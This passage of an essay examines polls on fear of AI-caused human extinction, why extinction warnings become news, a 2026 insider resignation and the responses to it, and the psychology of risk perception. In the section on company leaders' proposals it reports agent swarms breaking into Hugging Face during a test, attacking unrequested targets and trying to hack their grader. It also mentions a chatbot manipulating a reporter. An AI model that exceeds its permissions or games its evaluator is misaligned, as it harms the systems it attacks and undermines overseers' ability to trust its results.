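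The answers in that poll are not consistent with one another either. YouGov first asked how concerned people were about the end of the human race, without mentioning causes, and 43% were at least somewhat concerned. When it then asked the same people about particular causes, 66% were concerned that nuclear weapons would end the human race, and 46% were concerned that AI would. At least 23% of the sample must therefore have been concerned about nuclear weapons ending humanity but not about humanity ending. YouGov calls this the conjunction fallacy, which means rating a specific event above a general one that includes it, and the AI researchers' answers had shown the same pattern. Worries don't have to follow the rules of probability, but pollsters who ask about AI by name should expect more people to report concern than would raise it unprompted.

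### Which changes of wording matter

Two YouGov polls suggest that the way the question is asked has little effect on how concerned people say they are about extinction from AI. The first, of 20,810 adults in early April 2023, asked about extinction straight after a question that mentioned "profound risks to society and humanity". Critics suspected that this had frightened people. The second poll, of 1,000 adult citizens, asked about extinction first and left the question about a pause until afterwards. It also dropped a question about AI overtaking human intelligence, let people say that extinction by AI was impossible, and placed AI in a list of nine possible causes. In the first poll 19% were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned, compared with 18% and 28% in the second.

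YouGov gave three randomly chosen groups different versions of a question about pausing some AI development for six months. When the question included no arguments, 57% supported a pause. Support was 61% when the question cited technology leaders' fears, and 60% when it also included their critics' reply. Each group had only about 330 people, so the experiment could have missed a difference of several points, but it rules out a very large one.

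The answer options seem to matter more. *Politico* asked whether AI was good enough and development should pause, or whether development should continue because of the benefits, and 48% chose the pause. Quinnipiac offered four options the same month, and 30% wanted to stop developing powerful systems until somebody could evaluate their safety, while 47% wanted to slow down. Many who chose the pause in *Politico*'s poll would presumably have preferred slowing down if it had been an option.

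Survey results can also mislead when the question includes a condition. A survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns on AI risk, found that half of Americans thought it very likely that advanced AI would significantly harm humanity "if developed without proper safeguards". Someone who expects proper safeguards can agree with this and still feel safe.

Asking directly about a danger also brings out concern that people might not otherwise express. In spring 2026, YouGov's *AI* (2026) gave 1,099 adult citizens a list of feelings about advances in AI and let them choose as many as they liked. The top choice was "cautious", at 54%, and 47% chose "concerned". Far more people, 73%, told Quinnipiac they were concerned about the much more extreme possibility that AI threatens human survival. The September warnings may account for some of the difference, but people choosing from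 a list of feelings may not think of extinction unless someone mentions it.

### What has changed since 2023

YouGov's 46% from 2023 and Quinnipiac's 73% from 2026 don't establish a large rise, because the polls asked different questions. YouGov asked about AI causing "the end of the human race on Earth", while Quinnipiac asked about systems that could threaten survival. The softer wording also seems to have produced high numbers before the warnings of September 2026. In December 2025, YouGov found that 75% of 1,287 British adults were concerned that AI could eventually pose a threat to humanity, including 29% who were very concerned.

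MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* reports a survey of 1,110 American adults from late November and early December 2024 that repeated the older wording. It found that 36% were at least somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race, ten points below the 2023 figure, although chatbots had become much better and much more widely used in between. Among respondents who said they knew a great deal about AI, 49% were concerned.

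The clearest change since 2023 is that liberals have become more worried than conservatives about AI ending humanity. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42% of American liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about this in 2023. By 2026 the figure had risen to 61% among liberals but was almost unchanged among conservatives, at 44%. If liberals make up about a quarter of adults, their 19-point rise adds only about five points to the national figure, so a national average would show modest growth without showing that much of it came from liberals.

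President Trump has dismissed the warnings and opposed a slowdown, which may have kept his supporters from becoming more worried. But in the *Politico* poll, 60% of people who voted for him in 2024 saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, compared with 70% of Kamala Harris's voters. The parties differ more on how serious AI's risks are in general. From 18 to 21 September, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called them very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026).

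The September warnings about human extinction seem to have had little effect on some attitudes to AI. Quinnipiac found that 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, almost the same share as in its poll of 30 March.

### AI among the other ways humanity might end

In 2023, YouGov asked about nine dangers, and AI ranked fifth by concern. In YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 1,128 Americans chose up to three causes that they considered most likely to make humanity extinct. AI again ranked fifth, this time among eleven named causes.

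| Cause | At least somewhat concerned, April 2023 | Among the three likeliest, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons or nuclear war | 66% | 55% |
| Pandemic | 53% | 26% |
| Climate change | 52% | 34% |
| AI (with robots in 2025) | 46% | 16% |
| Asteroid | 37% | 22% |

People can be concerned about all nine dangers but can choose only three, so the difference between the columns is not a trend. AI's share falls proportionally more than the others' under that limit. Nuclear war keeps five-sixths of its share and AI only about a third, which puts AI below asteroids. Given the margin of error of 3.8 points, AI is also level with volcanoes and tsunamis, at 15%.

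The limit of three choices explains only part of this. The shares for all the causes, including "other", add up to 208%, and a tenth of respondents answered "don't know", so those who did choose picked about 2.3 causes each on average. Many people who left AI out could therefore have picked it as well. The 2025 question also asked which causes were likely, not which were worrying, and in 2023 AI ranked fifth of nine for concern but seventh for likelihood. The two measures can differ widely. In the case of an "act of God", 62% thought one at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, but only 42% were concerned about it. Some believers presumably expect such an end and do not dread it.

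Limiting respondents to three choices can reverse which political group appears more worried about AI. In the 2025 poll, 18% of Republicans and 12% of Democrats chose AI, although liberals had become the much more worried group in YouGov's 2026 figures. Climate change probably explains part of this, because 56% of Democrats chose it, compared with 12% of Republicans. A Democrat who chose nuclear war, climate change and pandemics could not also choose AI, even if she was very worried about it.

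AI also ranks low outside the United States. When YouGov asked the same question in nine countries in August 2025, 9% to 16% of people in each placed AI among the three most likely causes of human extinction, while 53% to 65% chose nuclear war. Countries differed much more on whether AI's benefits would outweigh its drawbacks. The share expecting this was lowest in the English-speaking countries, at 25% to 28% in Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States, compared with 42% in Denmark and 49% in Spain. In Britain, at most 16% chose AI as a likely cause of extinction in August, but 75% were concerned in December about a threat to humanity from AI.

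The public ranks the threats in nearly the reverse order from the specialists. Ord and the tournament's superforecasters both put AI well ahead of nuclear war as a threat to humanity's survival. But the superforecasters thought nuclear war was more likely than AI to kill a tenth of humanity. Some people may have that kind of catastrophe in mind when a pollster asks about extinction, since a war that killed five billion people would seem like the end of the world to most survivors.

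### Extinction beside the harms people already see

More Americans worry about familiar harms from technology than about the end of the human race. For *Technology and Its Effects* (2026), YouGov surveyed 2,177 Americans between 18 February and 1 March. It found that 41% were concerned that some technology would end the human race, while 84% were concerned about technology's effect on misinformation, 83% about privacy, 79% about children's development and 76% about government surveillance. These questions covered all technology, including phones and social media, so they do not measure fear of AI alone. People who had worked in the technology industry were no less concerned about extinction than everyone else, at 43%.

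In a British survey about AI by the Office for National Statistics (ONS, 2026), 81% of adults named difficulty in telling whether information is fake as a negative effect, 77% the use of personal data without consent, and 63% a higher chance of cybercrime. The question was about effects on people's own lives, so answers were unlikely to mention extinction, but the results show that most adults associate AI with more immediate harms.

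People can see even present harms as mainly other people's problem. In the nine countries YouGov surveyed, 45% to 66% of respondents expected AI to destroy more jobs than it created, but only 16% to 27% of workers were worried about their current job. People may think about extinction in a similar way, as a danger to humanity that won't affect their own lives soon.

### How few people put it near the top

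In Jain's poll for The Argument, 27% of voters thought extinction from AI likely, and 6% of the same sample listed AI among their top two issues. About 2% of voters both thought extinction likely and listed AI, while a quarter thought extinction likely but did not list it. So about one in fourteen of the voters who thought extinction likely ranked AI as a top issue, compared with about one in eighteen of the other voters.

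These fractions are approximate because of rounding, but they differ little, so expecting AI to kill everyone seems to make a voter only slightly more likely to treat AI as a priority. About two-thirds of the people who ranked AI near the top did not think extinction likely, so they must have ranked it there because of other worries, perhaps about jobs or data centres.

The phrase "don't care" in Jain's title overstates what the figures show. A voter who cannot pay the rent and has a sick child uses both choices on those problems and has none left for a future danger. British results suggest that other extinction risks rank no higher. Britons chose nuclear war most often when YouGov asked about causes of extinction, but the national issues they most often named to the ONS in June 2026 were the cost of living (88%), the health service (78%) and the economy (70%). A low ranking is therefore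 poor evidence that people have examined the case for AI risk and rejected it.

Support for action also shrinks when the drawbacks become clearer. Quinnipiac found that 86% would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, a burden that falls mainly on the companies. In the *Politico* poll, according to Sputnik, 43% would accept the United States falling behind other countries for the sake of safer systems, while 37% would run the risk to keep the country's lead. The policies are different, so the fall from 86% to 43% is only suggestive, but it fits the idea that concern about extinction is widespread and, for many people, not very firm.

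Jain thinks that could change fast, because AI's dangers remain theoretical for most voters until they feel them in their own lives. He compares AI with abortion in the United States. Polls had shown that ending the constitutional right to abortion was unpopular, but gave little warning of how badly it would hurt Republicans in 2022, after the Supreme Court ended it. The Argument's poll found a possible early sign of such a change with AI. Voters opposed a ban on automation in most industries, but not in software engineering and manufacturing, the two where AI had already arrived.

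## How extinction warnings become news

Surges of coverage like those of October 2023 and September 2026 depend on editors, who discard far more stories each day than they publish, using criteria that researchers call news values. Hardly any of these criteria concern how likely a prediction is to come true, so a warning of extinction can meet them better than reports of most of the harm AI is already doing.

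### What editors look for

Johan Galtung and Mari Holmboe Ruge drew up the classic list of what makes an event news in *The Structure of Foreign News* (1965), after studying how Norwegian newspapers covered crises in Congo, Cuba and Cyprus. Events got into the papers more easily if they were large, bad, unexpected and easy to understand, and if they involved powerful countries or a named person. Short events that fit between two issues of a daily paper, such as a murder, also had an advantage. A dam takes years to build, so it makes the news on the day it opens. Tony Harcup and Deirdre O'Neill revised the list in 2017, and their additions included conflict, exclusivity (one outlet has the story first) and how likely people are to share the story.

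| News value | Insider warns that AI may kill everyone | Software rejects qualified job applicants | Teenager dies after confiding in a chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| An event with a date | A resignation | None | A death, then a lawsuit |
| Magnitude | All of humanity | Many people, a modest loss each | One family |
| A person to follow | The insider | Applicants who rarely know | The child and the parents |
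| Conflict | Employee against employer | Hard to see | Parents against a company |
| Surprise | A maker condemns the product | Little | A helper does harm |
| Powerful people | Chief executives, senators | Seldom | Chief executives, judges |

An applicant rejected by biased software gets the same email as other rejected applicants. The bias shows only when someone compares thousands of applications, and the result is a percentage in a report. Such harms can still become big news. The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of families of childcare-benefit fraud, partly by using software that treated foreign nationality as a sign of risk. The families had been in trouble for years before this became a national scandal, and the government resigned over it in January 2021.

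Deaths linked to chatbots become news much faster than extinction warnings do. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversation with a Character.AI chatbot. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California who had confided in ChatGPT, died in April 2025. In both cases wide coverage began months later, when the parents sued, which gave reporters a date, a defendant and documents to quote.

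Extinction seems to meet these criteria well, yet existential risks appeared in only about 7% of the articles on AI's harms that Allaham and colleagues studied. The most likely reason is that extinction risk produces few events to report. Companies announce layoffs every week and courts hear copyright cases all year, but insiders seldom resign and warn that everyone may die. This would also explain why the coverage comes in bursts.

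### Whom reporters ask and whom they copy

A reporter with a few hours to write cannot test a claim about superintelligence, so she asks people whose jobs suggest they would know. Stuart Hall and colleagues called such people "primary definers" in *Policing the Crisis* (1978), because the first authoritative account of an event sets the terms in which everyone else has to argue. For example, a sceptic invited to respond to a warning about extinction spends the interview discussing extinction.

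Outlets also follow one another. In *The Boys on the Bus* (1973), Timothy Crouse described how reporters on an American presidential campaign asked the Associated Press's correspondent what the lead was, because their editors would question a story that opened differently from his. Copying is also cheap. The journalist Timothy B. Lee, quoted by Freethink, says shallow or sensational technology stories take fewer resources and often attract more readers.

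In 2023 a *Guardian* writer reported that an article on AI's worst cases had drawn five times as many readers as one on its best cases. That comparison is between disaster and good news, so it does not show that extinction draws more readers than fraud or deepfakes. Microsoft's chief technology officer called a story about an existing chatbot's misbehavior one of the most-read in the history of the *New York Times*. In it, the Bing chatbot "Sydney" tried to break up a reporter's marriage.

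### The July letter

On 28 July 2026 employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and 1,376 when Deseret News (2026) wrote about it in August. According to Willison, the signatories include Dario Amodei of Anthropic, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Ilya Sutskever, who had left OpenAI to start his own company.

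The signatories asked the US government to back an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They argued that AI might soon improve faster than people could understand or control it, and that society might then need the "option to buy time". They did not ask anyone to slow development yet. Deseret News summarised this as a much stronger request, to slow development until people can be sure of controlling the models.

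The employees' letter was also less of a revolt than it might seem. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman told reporters OpenAI had helped shape the wording.

### One resignation and what followed

On the evening of 8 September, Jacob Coxon, 27, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic, where he had worked for about six weeks, or at most a few months, according to Tenbarge (2026), in *I don’t believe AI will kill us all*. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast quantities of data. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives".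 He added that AI's own developers "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the decade is over, and that executives who sounded measured in the press expressed fear in private.

Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate in a race that nobody felt able to leave, and that private companies should not be making such a decision alone. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon did not call the safety work fake.

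The number in the headlines came from Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic. On 9 September he replied that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He personally put the chance above 10% within the next decade. He said Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and was not clearly on track to have one. He also called the risk from current models low, the news agency AFP reported in The New Indian Express' *'AI could kill us by decade-end'* (2026).

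Coxon's statement covers the period to the end of the decade, which was a little over four years away, while Hubinger's covers ten years. If the yearly risk were constant, Hubinger's 10% over ten years would come to about 4% by the end of 2030, and less if most of the danger comes later. Hubinger's estimate is far above the 3% by 2100 that the median AI expert gave in the 2022 forecasting tournament.

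News reports changed the claim slightly. *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* (Maxwell, 2026), on the website SFist, dropped "more than" from the headline, and the page's summary added "without proper safeguards", a condition that is not in Hubinger's post. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) kept "more than" but reported a chance that AI "could" kill everyone. Read literally, that is a much weaker claim, since anyone who thinks the risk is above zero agrees that AI could.

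The story spread quickly:

- **8 September.** The *Wall Street Journal* published an exclusive quoting Coxon 18 minutes before his first post, according to the blogger paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*.
- **9 September.** Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* that Hubinger's estimate was "not unreasonable".
- **10 September.** Coxon's post passed 150 million views, as Forlini (2026) reported in *Fortune*. Within about two days of the post, Senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell" and a former British Treasury minister had proposed a treaty on superintelligence.
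- **12 September.** The heads of four AI companies backed a slowdown.
- **17 September.** Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* (2026) profiled Coxon as the face of AI safety, nine days after hardly anyone had heard of him.

Television was still covering the subject late in the month. In CBS News' *AI risks* (2026), David Pogue interviewed Hinton and two other experts about the dangers, and asked Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google's AI programme, whether to take the warnings seriously.

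### What the company leaders proposed

Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, gives a timeline for 12 September. Amodei published an essay at 10 a.m. Eastern time. An hour later Elon Musk, who had pointedly stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown, wrote "Dario is right". Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m., and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the essay's direction correct at 7 p.m. Reporters therefore had a new statement from a famous person to cover every few hours.

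In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for changing his mind about speed. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. The agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the grader scoring them. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet through a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Berkowitz described this as a doom scenario that might be six months away. Such an attack would be an enormous disaster, but most people would survive it.

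Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the same access as an employee, which Anthropic committed to do immediately. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and on limits to how fast AI may improve without checks. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Amodei said explicitly that pacing does not mean halting training. Coxon had gone further, writing that the solution might require a temporary ban on making models more capable. Amodei told CNN on 13 September that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him", but he agreed more about the danger than about the remedy.

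### Why this warning and not the earlier ones

Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, counts at least four resignations or joint statements over safety since 2023 that preceded Coxon's post, most of them by more senior people. Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 drew about one million. Coxon's post had drawn 169 million by 13 September, about 28 times as many as Leike's.

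Lichtenberg calls Leike's post "nearly identical" to Coxon's warning, but to an editor the two were different news stories. Leike complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", which is a dispute about priorities inside a company. Coxon mentioned a date and said the companies were gambling with the reader's life.

The blogger paddo thinks the wording mattered less than the replies. Leike's and Sharma's former employers had mostly kept quiet, whereas Hubinger and two other Anthropic researchers publicly backed Coxon, and one of them called his account "broadly accurate". Their support gave reporters a second story and a number for its headline. The newsletter Interconnects instead stresses the timing. It argues that warnings about AI risk had gained little traction for years, but that a summer of break-ins and mathematical breakthroughs had made people more receptive by September.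 Garfinkle (2026), in *The AI apocalypse warning that finally went mainstream*, similarly argues that the message was old and that people were now frightened enough to believe it.

The July letter helps to separate these explanations. It came only six weeks before Coxon's thread, after OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, and had far more eminent names behind it. Yet Lichtenberg found that neither the letter nor any other earlier episode had set off such a rapid response from politicians of both parties. So neither prominent insiders nor a nervous public were enough by themselves. The letter lacked conflict, since it asked for "technical and governance tools" and its signatories' employers agreed with it. It also lacked a victim, since the passages that news reports quoted did not mention anyone dying. But this one comparison cannot rule out that the public also grew more nervous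 during August.

### How long alarm lasts

In *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), an essay about American concern over pollution, the economist Anthony Downs described how public attention to a problem tends to rise and fall, a pattern he called the issue-attention cycle. Experts worry about a problem for years while the public ignores it. Then a dramatic event alarms people, but they are confident that society can solve the problem without much sacrifice. They gradually learn how much sacrifice a solution would require. Some get discouraged, others get bored, and attention shifts to a newer problem. Interest occasionally revives, and institutions founded during the alarm usually outlast it.

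September 2026 looks like the alarmed stage. Members of Congress begged the Speaker of the House to keep them in session so that they could act. Amodei expressed the confidence that goes with this stage, writing that coordinated pacing would give companies time for safety work without their losing commercial advantage or America losing its lead. The drawbacks came up the same day, when David Sacks, a technology investor and former Trump administration official, objected that a slowdown would let adversaries catch up. Forlini complained that Coxon had not told people what to do. That is a little unfair, given his remark about a temporary ban, but a ban is the kind of answer that makes it clear what a solution would require giving up.

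Downs expected the cycle for problems that most people do not suffer from directly and that result from arrangements many people benefit from. Extinction from AI fits that description well, since no one has suffered from it and many people like using AI. He also thought that interest fades once a problem stops being exciting. Smog returns every summer, but extinction gets covered only when there is a new warning or break-in. The burst of coverage in October 2023 faded within months, although the British institute that now tests new models dates from that autumn. If Downs is right, the current burst will fade too, and what Congress and the companies set up while people are alarmed will matter more than how long the alarm lasts.

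### Warnings as advertising

Critics also argue that extinction warnings get coverage because the coverage suits the people who issue them. Michael Serazio, a professor of communication, notes in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* (2026) that OpenAI and Anthropic both hope to sell shares to the public at enormous valuations, and that investors who pay such prices want the most powerful technology in history. A technology that could end civilisation would presumably be powerful enough to be commercially useful. Serazio thinks a warning can be sincere and still work as an advertisement, "intentional or not", and he does not accuse anyone of lying.

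A warning about extinction gives customers less reason to stay away than a warning about a faulty product would. People can protect themselves by refusing to board a dangerous plane, but refusing to use a chatbot doesn't change their chance of dying in an AI takeover. This weakens the common argument that extinction warnings aren't marketing because no airline would advertise its crashes. The warnings might also impress investors.

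Serazio's own research contains better evidence against the theory. He studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes of empowerment and efficiency, which suggests that companies prefer to reassure people when they pay for advertising. Altman also said in September that OpenAI would not go public that year because it had too much safety work to do. He may have had other reasons for the delay, but a company that issued warnings to sell shares would more likely have gone ahead while the warnings were getting so much attention.

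Some people with nothing to sell have given the same warnings, which suggests that the warnings are not only marketing. Wiener worried about uncontrollable machines in 1960, when there was no AI industry. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely, and put the chance of a catastrophe at 10% to 20%. Coxon told Axios that he had left two months before his equity vested (Kanchwala, 2026, *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*). At least a quarter of the July letter's signatories withheld their names, so they gained no publicity from it. Giving up money is good evidence that a person believes what he says, but Coxon gained fame in return, and people have made sacrifices for many false beliefs.

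The science writer Philip Ball argues in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that the industry has imposed the story of AI destroying humanity by drawing on old tales of intelligent machines and a myth of brilliant men who build what nobody else can understand. Journalists, he says, then assume that the people who make the technology know best. When Hinton endorsed Hubinger's figure on *Newsnight*, the presenter answered only "Wow. Oh my god."

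Ball is right about the deference. Someone who spends years pretraining models learns a lot about how fast they improve but very little about how governments would respond to a rogue one, and a good interviewer would have asked Hinton which steps of the argument he found most doubtful. Ball's word "imposed" is harder to accept. Čapek's audiences wanted to hear about the robots even though he kept telling them that the play was about people. The industry was also divided, since Coxon's thread attacked two of its leading companies.

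### Rules that suit the speakers

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry turns regulation to its own advantage, for example through rules that only the largest companies can afford to follow. Late on 12 September, Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down voluntarily, before any law required it. If they refused, he wrote, people would know that the call had been "just another bid for regulatory capture" or an election-season trick.

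Anthropic did only moderately well by that test. It immediately promised to let outside evaluators in, and in October it announced that six people from METR had such access and that it could not veto their reports. It did not promise to slow down alone. But a company's result on this test doesn't show whether it is sincere or cynical. Suppose two companies want the whole industry to slow down, but either would lose its customers if it slowed alone. Each will keep racing and ask for a rule that binds both, however honest its fears are, and a cynical company would do the same.

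Asking whom the proposed rules would hurt is more informative. A limit on how fast the most advanced models may improve would restrain the leaders first and give smaller rivals a chance to catch up, whereas regulatory capture ordinarily protects the leaders. Expensive safety standards that apply to everyone could favor rich companies, which can absorb the expense more easily. Robert O'Callahan, a programmer who signed the July letter, rejects the suspicion about motives. In *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'*, O'Callahan (2026) says that everyone he knows who signed it is sincere, and suspects that critics look for hidden motives partly because they would find the warnings disturbing if they were true. His testimony is some evidence of sincerity, but his guess about the critics is the same kind of argument he objects to when they use it on him.

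Self-interest explains the leaders' choice of remedy better than it explains their alarm. Berkowitz suggests that backing a slowdown may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others, at a time when Senator Bernie Sanders was pushing to make the most advanced AI illegal. Amodei's pacing is much milder than what Sanders wanted, and milder than the ban Coxon had in mind. A chief executive can sincerely fear a disaster and still prefer to prevent it in a way that keeps his company in business.

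### Donors and publicists

The last explanation that appeals to self-interest is that wealthy donors paid for the panic. Freethink's essay holds three donors, Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried, responsible for hundreds of organisations concerned with existential risk from AI. It also says that the Future of Life Institute received more than half a billion dollars in cryptocurrency in 2021. Tenbarge describes the September alarm as a billionaire campaign to profit from people's panic. The suspicion is not absurd, because Moskovitz and Tallinn were early investors in Anthropic, but it is hard to see how calls to ban a company's main product would make its investors richer.

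Other critics focus on Coxon. Goertzel (2026), in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, argues that he belonged to the effective altruist movement before he joined either company, and that its members helped him time and amplify his exit. Goertzel, an AI developer, grants that Coxon's fear "seems heartfelt". On 24 September, Pirate Wires reported that a public relations firm called DEY. had been booking Coxon's interviews, although he had said he was not working with any outside organisation. One of Pirate Wires' unnamed sources also said the firm had booked Nate Soares in advance for interviews that coincided with Coxon's announcement. SmokingJoe (2026), in *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar*, reposted the claims on a conservative forum, and Smith (2026), in *AI 'Whistleblower' Said He Had No Outside Help. Then the Receipts Dropped*,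 repeated them for the conservative site RedState.

Some coordination took place, since the *Journal* had its exclusive before Coxon posted anything. Interconnects calls this opportunistic and normal, and thinks he probably asked safety groups to help spread the news. People who leave a company with a message usually do something similar, and so do companies. Organised support can explain why reporters found a well-prepared guest so quickly, but it explains much less of the size of the response. The same movement had money and press contacts when Leike resigned in 2024, and his post got only 6 million views. According to Interconnects, nobody involved knew that Coxon's post would spread so far.

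Readers would still be better off knowing who arranged an interview, and Freethink is right to advise reporters to ask who is giving a warning and who pays for their work. Reporters should ask the same about people who dismiss the warnings, many of whom invest in AI or build it. If Pirate Wires is right, Coxon misled people about the help he had, which gives them a reason to trust his account of himself less. It doesn't give them a reason to trust Hubinger's estimate less. Hubinger still worked for Anthropic when he gave it, and he had told other researchers the year before that he was very worried about future models.

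## Why extinction scenarios hold people's attention

Publicity helps explain how Jacob Coxon reached reporters, but not why so many people cared what he said. Psychologists have spent half a century studying why people fear some dangers more than others that kill far more people. Most of that research is about risks such as nuclear power and disease. Only a few studies are about AI, and fewer still are about AI killing everyone, so much of the evidence used to explain that fear has to come from research on other risks.

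### Dread and unfamiliarity

In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues had people rate thirty activities and technologies, from bicycles to nuclear power, on nine characteristics, such as whether people choose to run the risk. The ratings were so closely correlated that two dimensions accounted for most of the variation. In *Perception of risk* (1987), Slovic called these dread risk and unknown risk. A danger scores high on dread risk if it seems uncontrollable, catastrophic, deadly and involuntary. It scores high on unknown risk if it is new, hard to observe, slow to take effect and poorly understood by scientists.

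Dread strongly predicted how risky laypeople thought something was, while experts paid more attention to the number of deaths. Members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of thirty hazards, and experts ranked it twentieth. The members did not think nuclear power killed many people in an ordinary year, so they were evidently judging its risk by something other than the usual death toll.

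Nuclear power scored at or near the extreme on every undesirable characteristic. Pandemics and climate change probably evoke much of the same dread but differ in familiarity. *Credible Threat*, which applied similar ratings to both in 2020, describes climate change as an "old" risk that people may believe science knows a lot about, whereas the coronavirus was new.

AI seems to belong near nuclear power, among risks that are both dreaded and unfamiliar. In *Perceiving Digital Threats and Artificial Intelligence*, Carbone, Marcatto and colleagues (2025) asked 300 Italian workers about seven digital dangers, including phishing and identity theft, and only generative AI scored high on both dread and unfamiliarity. Yet they rated it among the two least risky overall. Perceived risk rose with dread for all seven dangers but had little to do with unfamiliarity, so unfamiliarity alone does not seem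 to make a danger feel risky. The workers were thinking of tools such as ChatGPT, however. An AI takeover would presumably score much higher on dread, because it is involuntary and uncontrollable by definition and might kill everyone.

The two camps of experts in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* also disagree about whether people can control AI. Dread may not be a single category, however. In *Public health crisis as a stress test*, which covers Covid, mpox and the vaccines against them, uncontrollability and involuntary exposure separated from the rest of dread in half the cases. If the same is true of AI, some people may fear losing control without particularly expecting to die, and a question about extinction would pick up both the fear of losing control and the fear of dying.

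### Memory and imagination

In 1973 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman played people recorded lists of names. Each list had 19 famous people of one sex and 20 less famous people of the other. Of the 99 people who judged which sex had appeared more often, 80 wrongly chose the one with the famous names, which were easier to recall. People estimate how common or likely something is by how easily examples come to mind, which Tversky and Kahneman called the availability heuristic. Sales of earthquake insurance, for instance, jump after an earthquake and fall as memories fade.

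People tend to judge an event more likely when examples come easily to mind. Because nobody has an AI takeover to remember, this availability bias should make people underrate the danger. *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) cites an argument that the bias leads people to neglect new kinds of risk and rare catastrophes. But imagining an event can partly substitute for remembering one. Before the 1976 American presidential election, the psychologist John Carroll asked some people to imagine Jimmy Carter winning and others to imagine Gerald Ford winning. Each group then thought the victory it had imagined was more likely.

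Public discussion can make a danger easy to imagine before anything happens. In *The Social Amplification of Risk*, Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988) argued that psychology, institutions and culture can magnify a hazard. They wanted to explain why risks that experts consider fairly minor sometimes cause great public concern. Hugo Neri and Fabio Cozman applied this idea to Twitter posts about AI from 2007 to 2018. They found that from late 2014 onwards people linked AI's risks mostly with existential threats, and that experts' public statements had caused this rather than any disaster. *Position: Stop Making Unscientific AGI Performance Claims* cites their work and notes that harms AI had actually done did not go viral.

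People can also change their minds quickly. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the Harvard audience's median estimate of existential risk from AI "developed unimpeded" rose from 50% to 70%, and that the people who knew least about the subject changed their views most. A vivid scenario could cause this shift, but so could hearing good arguments for the first time, and a survey taken before and after one event cannot distinguish between these explanations.

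### Negative headlines

The website Upworthy randomly showed visitors different headlines for the same story and counted the clicks. In *Negativity drives online news consumption*, Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023) analysed 12,448 of these experiments from 2013 to 2015, in which visitors saw headlines more than 205 million times. In a headline of average length, each extra negative word raised the click rate by 2.3%, and each positive word lowered it by 1%. The effect is reliable but small. About 1.4% of people clicked on a typical headline, so one more negative word brought in roughly 32 extra readers for every 100,000 people who saw it.

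The finding fits extinction less well than one might expect, because words of fear slightly reduced clicks, while words of sadness increased them. The researchers had predicted that fear would increase clicks too. Robertson and colleagues suggest that fear may influence what people share in public more than what they read in private. *Negative online news articles are shared more to social media* reports the result in its title, but it covers bad news in general rather than fear. None of this research was about AI. Since deepfake fraud is also bad news, a preference for bad news can't explain why anyone would prefer a story about extinction to one about deepfake fraud.

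### When the outcome crowds out the odds

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Probability Neglect* (2002) that when an outcome arouses strong emotion, people think about how bad it would be and largely ignore how likely it is. He drew on an experiment in which Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee asked students what they would pay to avoid a chance of either losing $20 or receiving a painful electric shock. The typical student would pay $1 to avoid a 1% chance of losing the money and $18 to avoid a 99% chance, but $7 and $10 to avoid the same chances of a shock.

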